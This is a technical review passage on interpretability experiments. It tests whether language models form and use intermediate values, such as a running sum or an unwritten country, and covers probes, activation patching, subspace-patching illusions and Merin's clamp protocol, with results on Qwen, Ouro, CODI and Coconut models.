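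An average gap can mislead in the same way. If 62 appears 12 layers before 47 in 60 prompts and 3 layers after it in the other 40, it appears six layers earlier on average, even though the answer came first in 40% of prompts. The results of a sweep should therefore include the gap for each prompt and the number of prompts where either value never reached the threshold. Gaps are also easier to compare across models as a share of total depth. Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth correspond best between a small and a large Qwen model, as if the large one stretched the same computation over more layers. A six-layer gap in a 32-layer model would then become a 15-layer gap in an 80-layer model, with no extra steps of computation.

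Plotting the whole curve for both values with the same readout shows whether they started together. Reporting the gap at several thresholds is a useful check. In the worked example, where the values start together but grow at different rates, the gap widens from five layers at a 10% threshold to nine at 90%. If 62 and 47 grow equally fast but 62 starts six layers earlier, the gap is six layers at every threshold. Low thresholds are closest to the starting point but most sensitive to noise. One layer after the start, the probability of 47 has risen only from 0.10% to 0.16%, a difference that would take many prompts to detect.

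## Which experiments can separate these explanations?

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the sticker problem, 24 + 38 − 15, when a researcher changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Model computes in steps | Parallel routes | 62 is easier to read | Probe adds up copies | 47 forms slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the readouts and try several thresholds | 62 still appears first | 62 may still appear first | Gap shrinks or reverses with matched readouts | 62 disappears with a readout that cannot add | Gap shrinks at low thresholds |
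| Ask a question that does not need 62 | 62 may fade | 62 may remain | No prediction | 62 remains | No prediction |
| Change "gets" to "loses" | The difference replaces the sum | The same, if the model forms a by-product | No prediction | Sum and difference are about equally readable in both versions | No prediction |
| Mention the 15 first | 62 or another intermediate still appears first | Accuracy holds up and 62 may disappear | No prediction | 62 and 47 may appear together | No prediction |
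| Replace 62 with 72 | Answer becomes 57 | Answer mostly stays 47 | Either answer | Answer stays 47 | Either answer |

The gap in the sweep is misleading if 62 is easier to read than 47 or if 47 forms slowly. In either case, the model may or may not use 62, so those two columns have few predictions. Researchers can test both explanations by changing the readout. To test for parallel routes or copied inputs, they have to change the problem or the hidden states.

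Changing the problem leaves several explanations possible. If a sweep still finds 62 when the question is how many stickers Maya gave away, the model evidently forms the total when nothing requires it, but it might still use that total when a question does. Changing the verb can rule out plain copies of the numbers, but a value formed as a by-product would also change with the verb. Reordering has so far provided mostly indirect evidence, such as the drop in accuracy when Yu reversed the equations. Only the experiment in the last row of the table directly tests whether the answer depends on 62.

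### Putting 72 in place of 62

Activation patching can make this replacement. The researcher runs the model on a second problem, the donor, whose intermediate value is 72, and saves one of the hidden states. They then run the model on the sticker problem, insert the saved state at the same position and layer, and run the remaining layers. If the model subtracts 15 from the total represented in that state, it will now answer 57.

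The donor 40 + 32 − 20 is a better choice than the more obvious 24 + 48 − 15. The answer to 24 + 48 − 15 is 57, so the output would be 57 whether the transplant carried over the intermediate 72, the finished answer or the 48. The donors in the atomic-number transplants have the same weakness. With 40 + 32 − 20, most of these possibilities lead to different answers.

| What the model takes from the donor | Answer to the sticker problem |
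|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 |
| The intermediate value, 72 | 57 |
| The finished answer, 52 | 52 |
| A copy of 40 | 63 |
| A copy of 32 | 41 |
| Copies of both 40 and 32 | 57 |

Even this donor can't distinguish a finished 72 from copies of both numbers that make it up.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on a multimodal model. In one pair of problems, the target had an intermediate value of 2 and then added 3. The donor had an intermediate value of 12 and an answer of 11. If the model used the transplanted 12, it would answer 15. The test covered 16 pairs at eight layers and three token positions, and no patch produced the predicted answer. In 24 of the 384 attempts, the model gave the donor's answer instead. If the donor had shared the target's second step, its answer would have matched the predicted one, and those 24 attempts would have looked like successes.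 The negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one would be, because each patch changed only one token at one layer, and the model could have used the original value from elsewhere.

Researchers can also patch the information that one position reads from another. Darade and Thorat did this with their base-conversion model. A probe could decode a quotient from the model that depends on the number N, the base B and the digit position D. If the output positions read that quotient, changing any of these three inputs in the donor should change the answer. Donors that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer. When the donor differed only in D, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

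A search for the attention connections the model needs supported this result. With about a fifth of the candidate connections kept, the model still got 93.4% of problems right. N, B and D reached the output positions along mostly separate paths, as expected if the model combines them late. The search did not show how the output positions combine them, so the model might still compute a quotient there.

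### What a patch can miss

A model that uses 62 may still answer 47 after the patch because another token also holds 62, later layers compute it again from 24 and 38, or a parallel route is strong enough to produce the answer on its own. Some components may contribute only when a researcher interferes with others. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence of such backup behaviour, which makes patching miss components that normally matter.

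Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that runs its layers up to four times, can undo a patch almost completely. Merin replaced the part of its hidden state that represents the answer with the same part from another problem. The model then wrote the other problem's digit in 0.9% of pairs when the patch was made after the first loop, 33% after the second, and 90% after the third. So if replacing the intermediate value after the first loop had no effect, we could not conclude anything about whether the model uses it. To interpret a negative result, we need a comparison patch that is known to work at the same place.

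### What a patch can add

A patch can also change the answer when the model doesn't normally use the intermediate value. For instance, the patched-in hidden state may carry the answer itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took states from written solutions and put them into prompts that asked for an immediate answer. On average, 17% of the states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B made the model answer correctly. These states came from late layers and could already have contained the result, so these results don't show that a direct answer depends on an intermediate value.

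A patch can also create a hidden state that the model would never produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that earlier work found such states across several kinds of intervention, though some are harmless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, also warns about them and recommends combining several tests. Patching should restore a behaviour, removing the same component should destroy it, and the effect should hold on new examples. Control patches of unrelated states help show that the effect is specific.

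The risk is greater when researchers patch only part of a hidden state. A patch of this kind copies the donor's values along chosen directions, the subspace, and leaves the rest alone. If h is the original state, h′ the donor's and P the projection onto the subspace, the new state is

h + P(h′ − h)

Patching only the subspace that encodes the intermediate value should let a researcher replace 62 without also copying over the donor run's answer or inputs. But Makelov and colleagues showed that subspace patching can activate a pathway the model wasn't using.

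Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers. The first differs between problems, but no later layer uses it. Later layers would respond to the second, but it is 0 in every problem. The original state is (0, 0) and the donor's is (2, 0), so replacing the whole state has no effect. A different patch changes the state only along the diagonal halfway between the two axes. The donor lies further along that diagonal, and copying this difference gives (1, 1). The output changes because the second number is now 1, although it was 0 in both problems. Makelov and colleagues found real examples of this illusion in the MLP layers of language models, and argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to it. Other researchers have disputed how common it is in practice.

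Training the subspace can make the problem worse. Distributed alignment search, a common method, adjusts a subspace until the patched model gives the answer that the researcher's theory predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined why such a subspace often changes the output more than the entire hidden state does. They proved that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole:

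effect of the whole ≈ effect of the chosen part + effect of the rest

Replacing part of a state can therefore change the output more than replacing the whole state only if the rest pushes the output the other way. If a full replacement moves the output by 1 point and the chosen part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the last hidden state along a trained direction changed the output three times as much as replacing the whole review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the full effect instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, the standard method also found effects at places where replacing the whole state had no significant effect.

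So a strong effect from a trained "62 direction" is not enough, and the researcher should also replace the whole state at the same place and report both results. Researchers can use Anthropic's Jacobian lens to choose directions without this kind of training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to exchange a state's values along two lens directions, such as those for "62" and "72", while leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The lens direction for "72" also makes the model more likely to say 72, so the researcher should look for the answer 57.

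### Merin's protocol

Merin's protocol is the most detailed attempt so far to distinguish copied, mixed and computed values. It starts with the copy ceiling, which can show that a hidden state combines the inputs but not that it adds them.

The operation swap tests for addition. Each problem has a twin that differs only in the verb, so one needs a + b and the other a − b. Merin removes the copied inputs from the hidden states by regression and measures how much of the remaining variance each result explains. Call these shares S₊ on the plus problems and S₋ on the minus problems:

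D₊ = S₊(a + b) − S₊(a − b)

D₋ = S₋(a − b) − S₋(a + b)

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the model represents sums more strongly than differences in every problem, D₊ rises and D₋ falls by the same amount, so the effect cancels out of I. A pass requires both D₊ and D₋ to be positive, and I to be clearly above zero and at least 0.30 of N, the average share of the result that each problem needs.

Merin used synthetic data to set the 0.30 threshold, because a hidden state might mix the inputs in a way that happens to favour the needed operation. Merin built 420 datasets containing copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no sum or difference as such. The highest ratio of I to N among them was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to get the threshold. None of another 420 synthetic datasets passed it.

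The last test, which Merin calls a clamp, checks whether the model uses the candidate value. It replaces the value's directions with those from another problem, after removing any overlap with the directions of the copied inputs. For comparison, Merin also replaces a random subspace and the whole hidden state. Merin counts the value as used if the clamp changes the answer as predicted in at least 10 percentage points more pairs than the random replacement does, and the confidence interval for the difference is above zero. It counts the value as unused if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Any other result is unresolved.

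Removing the overlap with a copied digit greatly reduced the effect of replacing directions in one experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B wrote short solutions such as "b = 5, a = 6". Replacing the directions for b before the solution began changed the value the model wrote for b in 30% of pairs. After Merin removed the overlap, the same replacement changed it in 2% of pairs. Replacing the copied digit's directions changed it in 96%.

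### The failed swap and the positive controls

The first version of the operation swap, which compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference, failed a basic check. Merin tried it on Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote an intermediate value, and it failed to detect that value as it should have. Probes read random functions of the inputs just as accurately at that point, so accuracy could not show which operation the model was performing.

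Merin then developed the version based on shares of variance and fixed its rules before trying it on new controls. It passed in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, again one token before the models wrote a value. A third control, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not count because the model solved only 78% of the problems, below the required 80%. Merin added the Mistral control after learning this.

The clamp passed two control tests. When applied one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate value, it made the model write the other problem's value in 61% of pairs. When Merin clamped the digit the model had just written, the final answer four tokens later changed as predicted in 81% of pairs. A random replacement had no effect in either test. Both tests are easy to pass, however, because the model was about to write the value or had already written it.

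A harder control used small transformers trained from scratch on a task with an intermediate value they never write. Each model combines two numbers, x and z, looks up the result in a fixed table and adds a third number, w, eight tokens later. In all five models, the share of pairs whose answer changed was 60 to 98 percentage points higher with the clamp at the right position than with the random replacement.

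Merin also trained five models on the same tokens but on a task that never needs that combination of x and z. In these models, the clamp had no effect, and a probe could read the combination no better than it could read random functions of the inputs. This is the strongest form of the test in the table's second row. A pretrained model might behave differently because it has learned from text in which totals are often useful.

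In the small models, the operation swap detected the intermediate value at every position where Merin tested for it, including those where the model didn't use it. The swap also gave a false positive in one of 270 new synthetic datasets. Passing the swap is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the clamp tests whether the model uses it.

### Where the model uses the country

Merin's result supports step-by-step computation in two-hop recall. The test used 1,038 cities that Qwen2.5-7B knew. When the clamp replaced the unwritten country at the city's token, the model named the new country's capital in 79% of pairs, close to the 85% reached by replacing the whole state. Replacing only the directions of the city's name had no effect, and neither did a random replacement.

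When Merin took the new country from a question about a person born there, rather than a question about a city, the clamp still changed the answer in 52% of pairs. The model seems to represent the country in the same form for both kinds of question, which would be hard to explain if the model went straight from city to capital.

The clamp never changed the answer when applied at the last token, where the country can be read with 92% to 100% accuracy but is only a leftover.

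Patching one layer at a time also shows at which layers the answer depends on each position. The table gives the share of prompts in which replacing the whole state made the model answer with the other country's capital.

| Layer | City's token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | 82–84% | 0–5% |
| 16 | 72% | 0–5% |
| 20 | 58% | 0–5% |
| 24 | 0% | 100% |

By layer 24, the city's token no longer affects the answer, and the last token determines the capital. This is better evidence of order than a sweep, because it depends on when each state affects the answer and not on when a probe can read it. It doesn't show exactly when the country forms, because the whole state also contains the city's identity. A patch at layer 4 could therefore change the answer even if the model looks up the country later.

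### An unwritten sum in Ouro

In Ouro-1.4B, the running total a + b had become readable beyond the copy ceiling once the answer's tens digit was in place, so Merin applied the operation swap there. On plus problems, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variance and a − b explained 0.4%, so D₊ is 0.2 points. On minus problems, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%, so D₋ is 0.7 points. This makes I about 0.63 of N, well above the bar. The signal still passed after Merin accounted for carrying and borrowing, but a + b then explained only 0.1 points more than a − b on plus problems.

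The readable value therefore depends on the operation, though it makes up a tiny part of the hidden state. The value could still be the answer with the third number added back.

The clamp did not settle whether the model uses the sum. Replacing the sum at the end of each of the first three loops changed the answer as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random subspace and 91% for the answer's own directions. Merin's original rule compared the sum's effect with that of a − b and classified the sum as unused. But in the small transformers, that comparison gave a weak result even for a value the models did use. When the sum's effect is compared with the random subspace alone, it falls between the two thresholds.

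Merin also looked for a running total before the model read the third number. The operation swap showed no clear sign of a + b at the end of the sentence that gives b. Replacing the whole state at every token in the tail of that sentence changed the answer in 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the token for b itself changed it in 91%. This model seems to take b from where the prompt mentions it, rather than use a total stored at the end of the sentence.

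### Re-testing the sub-answers

Kudo and colleagues concluded that models work out their sub-answers while writing a solution, not while reading the problem. Merin re-tested that claim in Qwen2.5-7B. In the direct-answer experiment from that re-test, a probe could decode the sub-answer b with up to 58% accuracy, but transplants hardly ever changed the answer.

The experiment paired problems that have different intermediate values but the same final answer. For example, a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2 and a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1 both give a = 6. If b = 4 is moved from the second problem into the first, a model that uses it should answer 5 instead of 6. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, so the model does not carry b past its equation as a separate value.

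This design cannot detect a finished answer, because both problems have the same answer. Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that had different answers. The model gave the donor's answer in about 8% of cases, which is above zero but below the 10% threshold. In a later, unplanned breakdown, Merin found that most of the effect came from the "=" just before the answer. Something at that token has a small influence, perhaps an early version of the answer or copies of the inputs.

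Most of the computation seems to happen in a few late layers. When Merin replaced one of the original numbers after layer 22 of 28, the answer still changed in 40% to 70% of pairs. Making the same replacement after layer 23 changed the answer in 1% to 3% of pairs. At that point, replacing the state just before the answer produced the donor's answer in 76% to 95% of pairs whose answers differed.

The model could still compute b and then a within those few layers at the answer position. With single-digit numbers, it could also be using a memorised table of all three inputs. When the model wrote out its solution in Kudo and colleagues' format, the protocol could not show whether the model had already formed b.

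### How far the protocol's results reach

The tests of computation and use cover only two pretrained models outside the controls, and the re-test covers only one of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues studied. In the pairs with equal answers, every number was a single digit and the sub-answer was at most 7. A model might handle larger numbers differently, because it can't memorise every combination.

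The clamp can also miss weak signals. A value's directions often overlap with those of its inputs, so removing the inputs' directions also removes part of the value. In the small transformers, removing the directions of both inputs left only 26% to 44% of the value's directions, and the clamp then detected the value in three of the five models. In one of the other two, it wrongly indicated that the model did not use the value, although the clamp without this removal changed 97% of answers. Merin's first clamps on direct answers kept only 35% to 54% of the directions for b, so their negative results are weak evidence. Replacing whole states avoids this problem.

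Merin fixed the rules for most of the studies in advance, but one person designed and ran all of them. The current version of the preprint dates from 13 November 2026, and no independent replication appears to have come out yet.

### Patching models that reason in hidden states

Some models do extra computation in hidden "thoughts" before they answer, which gives researchers natural places to intervene. CODI uses a fixed number of thoughts, six in these studies, and learns to match the hidden state of a version of itself that writes out its steps. Coconut feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input.

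*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* patched a three-layer CODI model trained on problems with one intermediate value. The model multiplies two inputs and adds 1, then multiplies the result by a third input and adds 1 again, all modulo 50. The logit lens could read the intermediate value at all six thoughts. The researchers then changed the second input and restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring the state at the marker before the first thought recovered every correct answer. Restoring it at the first thought recovered about 80%, and at the second about 70%. Restoring it at the later thoughts recovered none, so the logit lens had again found the value at positions where restoring the state had no effect on the answer.

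The third input went directly to the answer position without passing through the thoughts. In this model, an early intermediate value is part of a real two-step computation, and the final step can't happen until the third input arrives. The patches at the early positions may also have restored a copy of the second input, so they don't prove that the intermediate value alone was responsible.

With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable. When the researchers used a prime modulus such as 41, accuracy dropped and even those values disappeared. They attribute this to how much the model has to remember. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so much of the information about earlier steps no longer matters. Multiplying by a nonzero number modulo a prime loses no information, so the model has to keep track of all of it.

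In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent thought at a time to zero in CODI and Coconut models. On GSM8K maths problems, this changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers or more in several of the models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect often skipped the next thoughts and reached later ones directly, whereas in written solutions each step mainly affected the one after it. However, zeroing a thought puts the model in an unnatural state, and the study counted any change of answer, not only changes to the answer that would follow from a different intermediate value.

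*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison that patching alone cannot provide, between CODI and a control model trained with fixed, learned thought tokens and no feedback from one thought to the next. If readable intermediate values came from that feedback, they should have been rarer in the control. The logit lens showed correct intermediate values more often in the control than in CODI.

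They also removed all the thoughts from the trained models and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with an altered training schedule | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Control without feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% |

CODI and Coconut clearly benefit from their thoughts, but the control hardly does, even though its intermediate values are more readable than CODI's. With the altered schedule, Coconut did better without its thoughts.

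Despite that improvement, the thoughts could still have influenced the output while they were there. Aswal and colleagues replaced the original problem with a different one, restored the original hidden states at selected positions, and measured how far the output returned to the original. Restoring a single thought had only a small effect. In CODI and both versions of Coconut, restoring all the thoughts together had the largest effect of any set of positions, although the rest of the prompt still came from the other problem. A study that patched only one thought at a time would have greatly underestimated their influence.
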